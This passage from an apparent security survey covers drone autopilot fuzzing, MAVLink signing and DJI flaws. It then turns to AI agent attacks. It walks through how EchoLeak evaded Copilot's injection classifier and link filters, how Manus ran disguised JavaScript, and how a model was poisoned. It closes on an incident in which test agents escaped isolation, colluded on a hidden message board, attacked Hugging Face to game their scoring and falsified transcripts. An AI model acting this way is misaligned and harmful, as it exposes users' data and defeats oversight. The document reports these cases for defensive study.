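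PGFuzz tested 56 rules on ArduPilot, PX4 and a third autopilot, Paparazzi, and found 156 previously unknown bugs. Developers acknowledged 106 of them, meaning that they accepted the reports, but a fix may come much later or never. PGFuzz's total is nearly twice RVFuzzer's, but the totals can't be compared directly because the tools covered different programs and counted different kinds of failure.

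### Narrowing the search

Simulated flights take time, so later tools have concentrated on choosing which inputs to test. An autopilot with 1,000 settings has 499,500 pairs of settings. Running a one-minute simulation for each pair, with only one value per setting, would take 347 days on one computer. *ADGFuzz* (2026) uses "assignment dependency-guided" fuzzing, which chooses inputs based on how the program computes some variables from others. Two settings that never influence a common variable are unlikely to cause trouble together, so a tester can leave that pair until last.

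The need for people to write rules also limits these audits. *DronLomaly* (2022) avoids this by applying deep learning to flight logs to flag unusual behaviour. But unusual behaviour may be safe, and a flaw present in all the training flights would look normal.

Language models now do some of the auditing. Ramos Silva and Burke mention MAVAudit-Graph, in which several agents work together to test the security of drones that use MAVLink. Liang and colleagues want to automate the search for logic flaws like that of the circling drone. A model can read a manual and suggest rules far faster than a person can, and a simulator is a good check on its claims because an imaginary bug won't make the simulated aircraft misbehave. But the simulator can't catch a mistaken rule, so a model that misreads the manual may report correct flight as a bug or overlook a real one.

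### Which bugs are specific to flight

*An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2021) examined 569 bugs from the public records of PX4 and ArduPilot. Many were types that occur in any large program, but the study also identified eight types specific to drones: limit, math, inconsistency, priority, parameter, hardware support, correction and initialization bugs.

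Most of these bugs involve a value that the software accepts even though it is wrong for the aircraft. A limit bug, for instance, may let the climb rate or tilt angle exceed what the airframe can manage. A math bug might treat headings of 359 degrees and 1 degree as 358 degrees apart and turn the aircraft the long way round. The circling drone is an example of inconsistency, because its arrival check and flight controls used different target heights.

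The repair is often a few lines of code, such as a bound, a corrected formula or a step moved earlier in the sequence, but choosing the right lines is difficult. To lower a limit on tilt, for example, a programmer has to know how far a heavily loaded drone must lean to hold its position in a strong wind. Fixing a crash in a picture viewer doesn't require this kind of physical knowledge, because the programmer only has to stop the program from reading memory it shouldn't.

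Studies of public records also miss bugs that nobody reported. For example, an owner who loses a drone because of a bug may blame the wind and never report it. These studies reveal little about manufacturers that keep their records private. *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones* (2026) observes that research on defences relies on open-source autopilots, which differ from the closed products that most consumers fly.

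### The trust MAVLink places in a message

Ramos Silva and Burke estimate that the PX4 and ArduPilot autopilots run on millions of vehicles. Both use the MAVLink protocol, in which every message carries a checksum and a number for the system that sent it. The checksum reveals damage from radio noise, but it can't show who sent the message because anyone can calculate it. On an unprotected link, an autopilot can't distinguish the operator's ground station from another transmitter that uses the same number, and it will accept a new mission or a changed setting from either.

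MAVLink 2, the current version of the protocol, offers message signing as an optional remedy. The aircraft and the ground station share a secret key, and the sender adds 13 bytes to each message. These contain a link number, a timestamp and a 48-bit signature calculated from the key and the message. The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if its result doesn't match the signature. It also discards messages with old timestamps, so an attacker can't record a genuine command and play it back later.

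An attacker who guesses a signature has a one in 2⁴⁸ chance of being right. At 1,000 guesses a second, guessing correctly would take about 8,900 years on average. Signing doesn't encrypt messages, so an eavesdropper can still read the drone's position.

Signing is optional, and operators have practical reasons to leave it off. A drone works normally without it unless somebody attacks. To use signing, somebody has to load the same key onto the aircraft and every ground station that may control it, and a lost key can lock out the legitimate operator. Equipment that supports only the first version of MAVLink can't sign at all. Signing also adds 13 bytes to each message, which is a larger proportional increase for short messages. A heartbeat, which a system sends to show it is still present, grows from 21 bytes to 34, a noticeable difference on a slow radio.

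A gateway can make up for part of this. Ramos Silva and Burke treat the language model in their system as an "untrusted commander", and their server checks the model's commands against a separate geofence. In 110 trials that tried to make an aircraft leave the permitted zone, none did. By the 3/n rule, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.7 per cent. The gateway limits what the model can do, but it can't stop a stranger who sends commands to the aircraft by another route.

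#### A compromised drone as the attacker

Signing also assumes that whoever holds the key is trustworthy. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) summarises a presentation by the security researcher Nick Aleks, who reversed the usual direction of attack. He used a drone that an attacker already controls against other drones or the ground station, which trust it and have a connection open. He also disclosed vulnerabilities in MAVLink itself.

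A ground station has to process the positions, status messages, log files and other data its aircraft send. If its software mishandles any of this data, a compromised drone may be able to crash the program or take it over. Signing messages doesn't prevent this, because the compromised drone has the key it needs to produce valid signatures. If the whole fleet shares one key, that drone can also sign messages as the ground station. Giving each aircraft a separate key would prevent the impersonation, but the ground station would still need to treat every incoming message as possibly malicious. Laskov's short summary doesn't identify the ground-station programs at risk, so it is better evidence for the general argument than for any estimate of how many operators are exposed.

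### DJI's drones in 2023

Auditors can read PX4's source code and run it on a laptop. DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, publishes neither its source code nor a simulator that lets outsiders run its software, so Schiller, Chlosta and colleagues tested physical aircraft for *Drone Security and the Mysterious Case of DJI's DroneID* (2023). DJI drones broadcast a signal called DroneID so that the authorities can locate the drone and its pilot. The team found that other people could read it too.

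For the rest of the audit, the team built a fuzzer for DUML, the protocol that carries most of the communication inside and around a DJI drone. The fuzzer generated DUML packets, sent them to the drone and recorded which ones crashed its software. Checking for crashes was not enough here either, because some flaws only changed stored data, such as the serial number, as team member Thorsten Holz explains in C-UAS Hub's *Security vulnerabilities found in DJI drones*. To catch these, the team paired the drone with a phone running DJI's app, where an altered value would show up.

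*Security vulnerabilities detected in drones made by DJI*, from the Horst Görtz Institute for IT Security, describes tests of four DJI models, including the small Mini 2. The researchers reported 16 vulnerabilities, which DJI fixed before publication (Ruhr University Bochum, 2023). Some let a user change the drone's serial number or disable the tracking that the authorities rely on. In special circumstances, an attacker could bring the drone down in flight.

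This coordinated disclosure was successful, but the repairs left open the more basic question of which devices a drone should accept DUML commands from.

### CVE-2026-78306

In August 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database published *CVE-2026-78306*, which describes that weakness in 16 DJI models. They accept DUML commands over Bluetooth without checking who sent them. The Mini 2 is again among them, as are the Neo and the Mini 4 Pro that Xie and colleagues attracted with an umbrella. An attacker within Bluetooth range can change the drone's Wi-Fi password and then join its internal network. They can also disconnect the pilot, who may lose control and video during a flight.

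According to NVD, an attacker on the internal network could "potentially" reach the flight controls. The Bosnian news site Mondo reports that, under controlled conditions, the researchers changed the network's name and password, reset the wireless connections, altered settings, deleted stored data, and restarted or switched off the device. They did not show that they could send flight commands. Even so, an attacker may be able to crash a multirotor by switching it off in the air, but Mondo doesn't report whether the shutdown command worked in flight.

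Bluetooth usually reaches only tens of metres, so an attacker would have the best chance near take-off or landing. The flaw has a severity score of 8.5 out of 10, partly because the attack requires no password and no mistake by the owner.

Lutra Security's *DJI Drone Bluetooth Interface Unauthenticated DUML Command Execution* (2026) credits Abdelrahman Yousef and Jordan Samhi with discovering the vulnerability. CIRCL, the Luxembourg incident-response centre that assigned its number, reserved and published the record on the same day, 24 August. Those dates can't show when the researchers told DJI or how long the company had to respond. The record's only reference is a page on DJI's support site.

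#### Whether a fix exists

Public accounts disagree about whether a fix is available. Mondo tells owners that the latest firmware protects them. NVD states only that a firmware update from the vendor is required. HOL, which tracks vulnerabilities, listed no fixed version on 9 October, and OffSeq's *CVE-2026-78306* (2026) still listed none on 21 November, 89 days after publication. By then proof-of-concept code was public, although nobody had reported a real attack.

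The version numbers don't show whether DJI has fixed the flaw. For the Air 3S, the record lists versions up to and including 01.00.1400 as affected and classes all others as unaffected. DroneXL's *DJI Air 3S Firmware v01.00.1900 Lands With Six Others and No Details* (2026) reports that DJI released a newer version on 13 November, with one line of notes and no mention of any fix. That version may well fix the flaw. But 01.00.1400 could just be the newest version the researchers tested, in which case later versions might have the flaw too. Installing the update is still sensible, but it doesn't prove that the drone is safe.

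#### A favourable assessment of the same model

Three months before the record appeared, DJI (2026) published the results of a security assessment of the Air 3S and a larger drone, the Matrice 4E. OnDefend, an American security company, bought the consumer units in shops without telling DJI and tested them between October 2025 and March 2026. It reported ten low-risk findings, thirteen observations and nothing more serious, and saw "no viable pathways for hijacking or weaponization".

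That result is hard to reconcile with a flaw rated 8.5 in the same model. OnDefend may have tested a firmware version without the flaw (DJI warns that the results apply only to the versions tested), or may not have sent DUML commands over Bluetooth. It may also have seen something similar and judged it minor, since DJI mentions "wireless hardening" among the low-risk findings. DJI had authorised the assessment and was using it to appeal against the US Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) decision to put the company on a list of equipment it considers a security risk. None of this shows that OnDefend did poor work. It was mainly checking for hidden transmitters, data sent abroad and ways to hijack the drone, and a team focused on those can overlook an absent password check.

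### Getting a fix onto the aircraft

Fixing a DUML flaw in 16 models requires 16 firmware packages, because each model has its own version. Some updates also have to reach several devices at once. When DJI updated the firmware of its Avata drone, it also released new versions for two models of goggles and the phone app. DroneXL reports that this was the Avata's first new firmware since December 2023, so owners of a model can wait years for an update.

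Even after a manufacturer releases an update, the owner usually has to notice it, charge the drone and its controller, and install it by hand. Some owners have reasons to hesitate. One Matrice 4 owner told DroneXL that the firmware of 5 November blocked the drone from flying with another manufacturer's battery, a change that DJI left out of its release notes. A company with dozens of such batteries could reasonably test the next update on one drone first. If DJI also leaves security fixes out of the notes, the company can't judge the risk of waiting.

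Older models may never receive a fix. Rotate Pilot's *Some DJI users face September support cutoff for older hardware* reports that DJI planned to end support for four enterprise products on 1 September 2026, a week after the Bluetooth flaw became public. Those products aren't among the 16 models, but any flaw that researchers find in them now will probably remain unfixed. NVD's *CVE-2026-1743* (2026) describes a weakness in how the Mavic Mini, Spark and other early models pair over Wi-Fi. The attack is difficult, but the method is public, and the entry states that DJI did not respond to the report.

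Regulation can also make drones harder to patch. The FCC's restrictions on foreign drones might have blocked updates to aircraft Americans already own. DroneXL's *Firmware update* reports that in May 2026 the agency extended a waiver allowing such updates until at least January 2029. DroneXL interprets this as the FCC accepting that cutting off patches would do more harm than the ban was meant to prevent.

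An attacker may also be able to interfere with the update itself. A second record from 24 August, Lutra Security's *DJI Drone FTP Service Allows Unrestricted Storage Consumption of the /blackbox Directory* (2026), describes a file service whose built-in password is the same across the affected models. Someone on the drone's internal network could fill its storage, which might prevent it from recording flights or installing new firmware. A factory reset does not delete the files, so an owner who waits too long to update might be unable to install the fix.

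#### Testing the repair in flight

A repair to flight software can itself cause an accident, so the developer has to check more than whether it fixes the original fault. *PatchVerif*, by Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2023), automates part of that check. It runs the old and new code in simulation, searches for inputs that make the two versions fly as differently as possible, and checks whether the difference is harmful. It found 115 previously unknown bugs in ArduPilot and PX4. Developers acknowledged 103 of them and had fixed 51 by the time of publication.

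Simulation covers only the aircraft that somebody has modelled. A company that builds a crop sprayer on PX4 may have changed the code, the motors and the weight, so it has to merge the official repair into its own version and test the sprayer in flight again with full and empty tanks. Testing four loads in three wind conditions on each of five airframes would take 60 flights per patch. A small manufacturer may prefer to save flights by collecting several patches and testing them together, but customers' drones keep the flaws in the meantime, and the repairs are already public in PX4's code.

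## Case reports: flaws found in agent products already in use

Microsoft can repair its Copilot assistant centrally, but it took from January to May 2025 to fix a flaw that could have let a single email leak a company's files. Reports on products in use show how real permissions and safeguards interact and how vendors respond when they learn of a flaw. Experiments with simulated tools can't show either. Security companies write most of these reports, and many of these companies sell a remedy for the problems they describe.

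### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching the emails and files that the employee can open and adding the relevant ones to the model's prompt. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), an academic reconstruction of the flaw, reports that more than 10,000 businesses had adopted Copilot by mid-2024. A stranger who can't question a company's Copilot can still email an employee, and Copilot may later retrieve that email together with confidential documents.

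Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found a way to use this in January 2025. Its attack had to get past four obstacles.

Microsoft used a classifier to detect planted instructions, but Aim Labs got past it by writing the email as if it were addressed to the human recipient. Copilot couldn't send the confidential data out by email, so the planted text instructed it to include a link in its answer with the data in the link's address. Microsoft's software removed external links, but it missed those written in one particular format.

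The user would still have had to click the link, so Aim Labs replaced it with an image, which the chat window loads automatically. The last obstacle was that the window could load images only from approved domains. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request, so that service would have delivered the data to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, and the user would have seen a broken image at most.

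Aim Labs calls the technique "LLM Scope Violation", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). Copilot was another confused deputy, since it used the employee's access on behalf of a stranger.

Three of the four obstacles were ordinary web software, and a reviewer could easily have rated each gap as minor. A missed link does little harm if nobody can plant one, and an approved Teams address looks safe if the request contains no secrets. Adding safeguards also helps less than it seems to. Suppose each of the four takes 100 tries to get past. An attacker who had to guess all four answers at once would face 100⁴, or 100 million, combinations, but one with their own Copilot account can work on one safeguard at a time and would need about 400 tries.

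This probably explains why earlier testing missed the chain. A tester who checks the domain rule tries an unknown domain, sees the software block it and records a pass. To find EchoLeak, the tester would have had to start with the stranger's email and follow the data until it left the system.

Aim Labs reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft made its first changes by April and completed a fix on its servers in May. Among other changes, Microsoft reportedly stripped this kind of link and embedded images from incoming external mail, and added an option to keep external messages out of Copilot in some contexts. On 11 June it published an advisory, CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously. Microsoft says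 no attacker reached sensitive user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*.

Researchers demonstrated the EchoLeak flaw, and Microsoft repaired it before anyone is known to have abused it. Reddy and Gujral therefore go too far in calling it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a production system. Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the method as an extended variant of a leak already seen in a dozen products, in which a model writes private data into the address of a link. EchoLeak added a way to do this without a click, against a widely used product that already had several defences.

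### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells AgentCore, a platform on which companies build and run their own agents. A starter toolkit can automatically set up everything an agent needs, including a role, which is an identity with a list of permissions. Researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that the role's permissions were too broad, covering resources across the customer's whole AWS account.

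An attacker who took over one agent could read or alter the memories of all the others, start other agents, and run code through interpreters with greater permissions. The attacker could also download the packaged software of any other agent in the account. Reaching another agent's memory required its identifier, which is hard to guess, but Unit 42 found the identifier inside the downloaded package.

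Zenity Labs, part of another security company, found a way to start an attack. According to SC Media's summary of reporting by The Register, a single prompt could make an agent request temporary credentials from an internal AWS service and reveal them. AgentCore used the older version of that service, which answers a simple request. The newer version requires the caller to obtain a session token first, which makes it much harder to trick a program into fetching credentials.

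A developer who tested one agent would have been unlikely to notice the broad role. Excessive permissions don't make a task fail, and with only one agent in the account, there is no other agent's memory to read. The fault appears when the company adds a second agent that handles more sensitive work, perhaps months later and in another department.

AWS fixed the two weaknesses at very different speeds. Zenity reported its findings in December 2025, and by February 2026 AgentCore used only the newer credential service. Unit 42 reported the broad roles on 17 November 2025. AWS asked for details in December and sent clarifications in January, then added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing. It told Unit 42 that the default roles "should never be used in a production system". Unit 42 published its findings on 8 April, according to SecureW2's *AWS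 Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*. SC Media reported that the excessive permissions remained until about September 2026, roughly ten months after Unit 42's report to AWS.

AWS's initial warning helped only the customers who read it, and it did not change the roles they had already created. AWS later decided to change the permissions, which suggests that the warning had not been enough. There is still a case for the first response, because a toolkit for beginners has to work before the customer has designed any permissions, and each customer knows best what its agents need.

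AWS treated another fault in the same toolkit quite differently. In a bulletin dated 16 March, AWS (2026) told customers to upgrade because a missing ownership check on a storage location could let an outsider insert code while an agent was being built. The missing check had an obvious fix that AWS could release in a new version. An over-generous default is a deliberate choice, and vendors seem much slower to call that a vulnerability.

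#### Later flaws in the same platform

The broad roles mattered more as researchers found other ways into AgentCore. The security company BeyondTrust examined a helper function that installs software packages for an agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* explains that a specially written package name could run a command inside the sandbox, where BeyondTrust read the credentials of the sandbox's role. AWS had tried to list the dangerous characters but missed some. It replaced the list with a stricter rule in version 1.6.1. BeyondTrust got around that rule too, and AWS fixed the second flaw in version 1.18.1.

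The attack did not breach the sandbox itself. An attacker also needed some control over the package name and a sandbox with a role attached. The damage depended on what that role allowed, so the flaw would have given an attacker little where companies had kept permissions narrow.

A third flaw bypassed the model. In August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented their finding that several harnesses never checked whether a tool call had come from the model. On AgentCore, a logged-in user could submit a ready-made call and the harness would run it. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) points out that system prompts and content filters could not stop several of the attacks because the model never ran. Training models to resist injection is irrelevant to a flaw like this one, and so are the competitions that measure that resistance.

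AWS corrected its hosted service by 31 July, and customers didn't have to do anything. Ingber and Ivgi say that AWS built the service on Strands, an open-source library, and that a comparable shortcut was still in the public Strands code on 5 August. In April, somebody had proposed removing it and warned of this risk, but the proposal was closed in June without being adopted. A company that uses Strands is exposed only if strangers can submit structured messages to its agent or alter the stored conversation.

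### Manus and the late warning

Manus is a general-purpose agent that runs each task on a separate computer in the cloud. Adversa AI's *Manus Agent Security Risks* reports that Manus can connect to services including Gmail, Google Drive, Stripe and GitHub, fully control the task's computer, and use the network without restriction. Adversa AI sells security services, so it has an interest in emphasizing risks, but an agent with this much access could do harm if it followed instructions planted in an email.

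Salt Labs, the research team of Salt Security, sent an email with a hidden instruction to a Gmail account connected to Manus. Manus identified the instruction as malicious and told the user. But TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* (October 2026) reports that the researchers concluded Manus had begun to follow the instruction and stopped only because a security mechanism recognised the action as dangerous.

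They therefore looked for an instruction that the mechanism wouldn't recognise. Common encodings failed, but an obscure way of writing JavaScript worked because Manus tried to make the text readable by running it. The code ran on the server before the user received the warning.

Manus checked the disguised email too late. It couldn't judge the text until it had decoded it, and in this case decoding the text meant executing it. A test that recorded only whether Manus warned its user would have given it a pass on both the plain email and the disguised one, so the tester also has to record when the warning arrives and what has happened by then. A late warning still has some value because the user can disconnect accounts and look for damage, whereas an EchoLeak victim would have had no reason to look.

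Salt Labs ran only a harmless test statement, which proved that a stranger's email could become running code but not that the code could have read the user's mail. Each task also ran on a separate computer, which should have kept other users' work out of reach. Salt Labs reported the flaw through Meta's bug bounty programme and says it no longer works, but TechRadar does not give the dates of the report or the fix.

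Embrace The Red's *How Prompt Injection Exposes Manus' VS Code Server to the Internet* describes an earlier demonstration in which a document took over Manus. Text planted in a PDF made the agent open a code-editing server to the internet and give away its password. The agent could easily send the password out because it could visit unknown websites without anyone's approval.

### Four findings in July 2026

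The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) argued that four pieces of research from that month revealed the same flaw, in which the model behaves properly but what surrounds it fails.

The best documented of the four cases involves Claude for Chrome, a browser extension from Anthropic that can read and act on web pages. In an earlier attack called ClaudeBleed, another extension could give Claude any instruction. Anthropic responded by limiting these requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, Google Docs or calendar. Manifold Security then found that Claude for Chrome didn't check whether a real person had clicked to start one of these tasks, so another extension with access to Claude's website could fake the click.

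By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw's severity 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 when the user let Claude act without asking. The flaw affected every Claude model that Manifold tried, because the fault was in the extension. The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version current in July and independently confirmed that the check was missing.

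In the second study, researchers emailed an agent that keeps notes about its user between sessions. In more than half of cases, it saved the attacker's instructions to its memory without any warning. The benchmarks in Chu's survey don't test for this kind of delayed attack. Katie Paxton-Fear and two colleagues at the security company Semgrep attacked the model itself. With ten tainted training examples, about an hour and less than £75, they made a freely downloadable model write code with a hidden security hole, even for requests it hadn't seen in training. Larger models were easier to poison.

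The fourth study, by PromptArmor, tracked 2,517 connectors, which link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services, and found that 931 changed within six weeks. Vendors added 1,686 tools to connectors already in use. Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, none of which could destroy data, to 24, including four that could. An agent that met Meta's Rule of Two when a company approved it could therefore break the rule later without anyone at the company changing a setting.

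| Finding | What went wrong | Who could repair it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forged click | The extension accepted a click without checking its source | Anthropic, with a small code change |
| Poisoned memory | The model followed an email and saved what it had been told | The agent's developer, by restricting what can enter memory |
| Poisoned model | The model had learned the harmful behaviour in training | Whoever trains or selects the model |
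| Changing connectors | Permissions grew after approval | The connector's vendor, or a customer who reviews each change |

The Next Web is right that all four flaws involve trust in something nobody had checked. But its claim that the model behaved correctly is true only of the forged click, which even a perfect model would have received. The agent with the poisoned memory followed a stranger's instructions, and the poisoned model was itself the flaw. Unchecked trust is too broad a cause to show developers what to repair. Checking clicks, for example, would not fix a poisoned model.

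### How reports reach vendors

People who find a flaw can report it in several ways. Aim Labs wrote directly to Microsoft's security response centre. Other companies run a bug bounty, which pays for reports that meet published rules, or a disclosure programme, which accepts reports but may not pay for them.

*Pwn the Enterprise*, the written companion to a set of demonstrations, describes an attack on ChatGPT by someone who knew only the victim's email address. It says the attacker could control current and future conversations and search a connected Google Drive for access keys. The reward was a modest $1,111. The entry lists the problem as fixed and explains in brackets that the researchers' injection no longer works. The underlying flaw may remain, because a vendor can block one wording of an injection and leave the same route open to others.

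A vendor may also fix a reported flaw without telling customers. Amazon Quick, a business data service from AWS, lets administrators switch off its chat agents. Jason Kao of Fog Security found that this only hid the agents from view, and that a direct request to the server still got an answer. According to Help Net Security's *Amazon Quick authorization bypass let users reach blocked AI chat agents* (2026), Kao reported the flaw on 4 March 2026 and AWS had fixed it everywhere by 12 March. AWS rated its severity as "none", published no advisory and didn't tell customers.

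Eight days is a very good response time, and Kao saw no access from one customer's account to another's. But some of these administrators may have assured an auditor that nobody could use the agents. Even after the repair, they needed to know that this had been untrue.

CVE records are a poor guide to such repairs, and to the number of agent flaws, because vendors differ on when a flaw in a hosted service should get one. Microsoft published a record for EchoLeak and AWS published one for the forged tool calls, although neither fix required customers to do anything. As of 14 July, The Hacker News had found neither a CVE record nor an advisory for Claude for Chrome.

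#### What vendors decline to count

Anthropic closed both of Manifold's reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report, which remained open pending a complete fix, already covered the underlying cause of the forged click. The other report concerned a setting in the side panel's address that turned off permission requests. Anthropic classed this report as informative because only the extension could create that address, and only for tasks the user had already allowed to run unattended.

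The second reason is reasonable on its own, because an attacker would need another flaw to exploit the setting. But EchoLeak consisted of gaps of this kind. The first decision is harder to assess. Anthropic marked the internal report as resolved before 9 June, yet Manifold found the code unchanged on 7 July, eight versions after the one it first examined. Outsiders couldn't tell whether a fix was still coming or the company had decided to accept the remaining risk.

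In August 2026 Notebookcheck reported that some makers of AI browsers had described behaviour found by Zenity as intended. Perplexity blocked its browser's access to files on the user's computer, but Zenity got past the block twice. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, says that this "is not a bug we can patch away", because the assistant has to combine material from many websites in one session, which browsers normally prevent. If he is right, a vendor that accepted the report would be admitting a fault in the product's main feature, which gives it a motive to call the behaviour intended. The vendor would also have no good way to meet the usual request for a patch.

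#### A proposal for AI flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a broader system for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI. Researchers would report flaws on a standard form and follow rules of conduct when looking for them. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security bugs, and would promise not to sue people who test in good faith. Shared infrastructure would pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect, because an attack on one company's model often works on another's.

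The cases from 2026 suggest that companies have taken up parts of this separately. Meta and AWS had programmes that accepted reports about agents, and Fog Security's technical report is public on HackerOne, the platform that handles AWS's programme. A shared channel would have been useful for the forged tool calls, because Ingber and Ivgi found related weaknesses in products from AWS, Google and Vercel, and other makers of harnesses may have taken the same shortcut without knowing it was dangerous. Published cases are weak evidence about the need for legal protection, since a researcher who feared a lawsuit would probably not have published.

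### Exploitation and frequency

A vendor's statement that it has no evidence of exploitation is only as reliable as its logs' ability to show an attack. BeyondTrust noted that an attacker using AgentCore's credentials might look like a normal application in AWS's records. In EchoLeak, the data would have left through a Microsoft service that also handled legitimate requests. Vendors may well have searched carefully, but outsiders can't repeat the search.

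The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common such flaws are. Suppose a team examines 40 products and publishes articles about the three it broke. Readers can't tell whether the other 37 were secure or the team ran out of time. Researchers also prefer well-known products, so a small company's agent may have no reports because nobody has tested it. Four findings in ten days of July may be partly due to the approaching August security conferences.

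Commercial interests affect some parts of a report more than others. Zenity announced a security product for AgentCore in December 2025, the same month it reported the platform's flaws to AWS. Unit 42 called its finding "Agent God Mode" and followed the technical account with a list of Palo Alto Networks products. Such companies have reason to choose a frightening name, a high severity score and a remedy they sell. They have much less freedom to invent a flaw, because the vendor can try to reproduce it. Vendors have reason to rate severity low. In the Amazon Quick case, a disabled agent answered and AWS changed the server within eight days. A customer can use those facts to judge how serious the flaw was for its own business, without adopting either side's rating.

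## Incident reports: agents and drones that did harm in operation

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of their hacking ability, and no outsider had planted instructions in them. OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

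Incident reports describe actual harm, under the permissions and monitoring in place at the time. But somebody has to notice the harm first, and the company whose agent caused it usually has the fullest records.

### The Hugging Face breach

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known weakness, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI turns off the filters that normally block hacking to measure everything the model can do, and relies on an isolated environment to keep the agents away from real systems. In July the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a service inside that environment and reached the internet.

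OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, accounted for less of it and ran with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them, at most 6 per cent, found a way to leave messages for one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The other 500 weren't necessarily more cautious, since the vast majority of the agents using the message board on the afternoon of 11 July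 joined the attack.

Sharing discoveries made the agents far more dangerous than the same number working alone. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a usable password. If they work separately, on average one agent will end up with a password. If they share what they find, there is a 63 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that all 1,000 will. Something like this happened on 10 July, when one agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them for the others.

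According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets. They took full control of at least one machine, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for other services. They went from the first worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. One agent altered a private source repository and proposed merging the change, but nobody merged it. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper article, adds that Hugging Face found the agents had reached five customer datasets but had not affected its other models, applications or software packages.

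The agents also stored stolen material in someone's account at another company and broke into a customer's application on the cloud service Modal. Modal says its own platform was unharmed.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI explains the attack as reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers didn't intend. It believes the agents were looking for the solutions to their tasks. Fortune (2026) gave the same explanation in July and suggested that the models may not have considered this cheating.

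Wijk and colleagues reached a different conclusion on both points. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, not to steal answers. Agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

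As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to defeat. An agent could probably have submitted the flag and passed without attacking anyone.

The disagreement affects which fix to choose. Keeping test answers off the internet would remove the reason to steal them, but it wouldn't stop an agent that already has the answers and is trying to find out how the scoring works. Wijk and colleagues have the better evidence, because they analysed the messages themselves and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions. AI agents that they describe as often unreliable did much of this analysis, so their exact counts are less certain than their general finding. Some of the attackers had also tried to falsify their own transcripts, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated.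 OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use.

#### Tasks that nobody could solve

The two accounts agree that impossible tasks were important. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the message board came from this group. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

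(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible. ExploitGym wasn't meant to include impossible tasks, but it isn't always easy to tell whether someone can exploit a given weakness. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to join the board.

Earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice social-media site that offered no way to set the time. The agent gave itself administrator rights on the machine, changed the time and received its reward. OpenAI searched the records of one training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing became more common as the run went on.

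Ramos Silva and Burke could stop their drone from flying into the ground by adding the one tool it lacked. OpenAI says it tries to repair faulty training tasks but can't easily ensure, at its scale, that every task has an intended solution.

### The warnings before July

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble weeks earlier. On 12 May, an agent that couldn't find a file left a note in the shared service that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began answering such notes the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's report that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

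| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still didn't understand the board's significance in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
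| 5 July | The shared service had failed, and responders found that someone had taken it over with administrator rights | OpenAI took it offline, withdrew credentials, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
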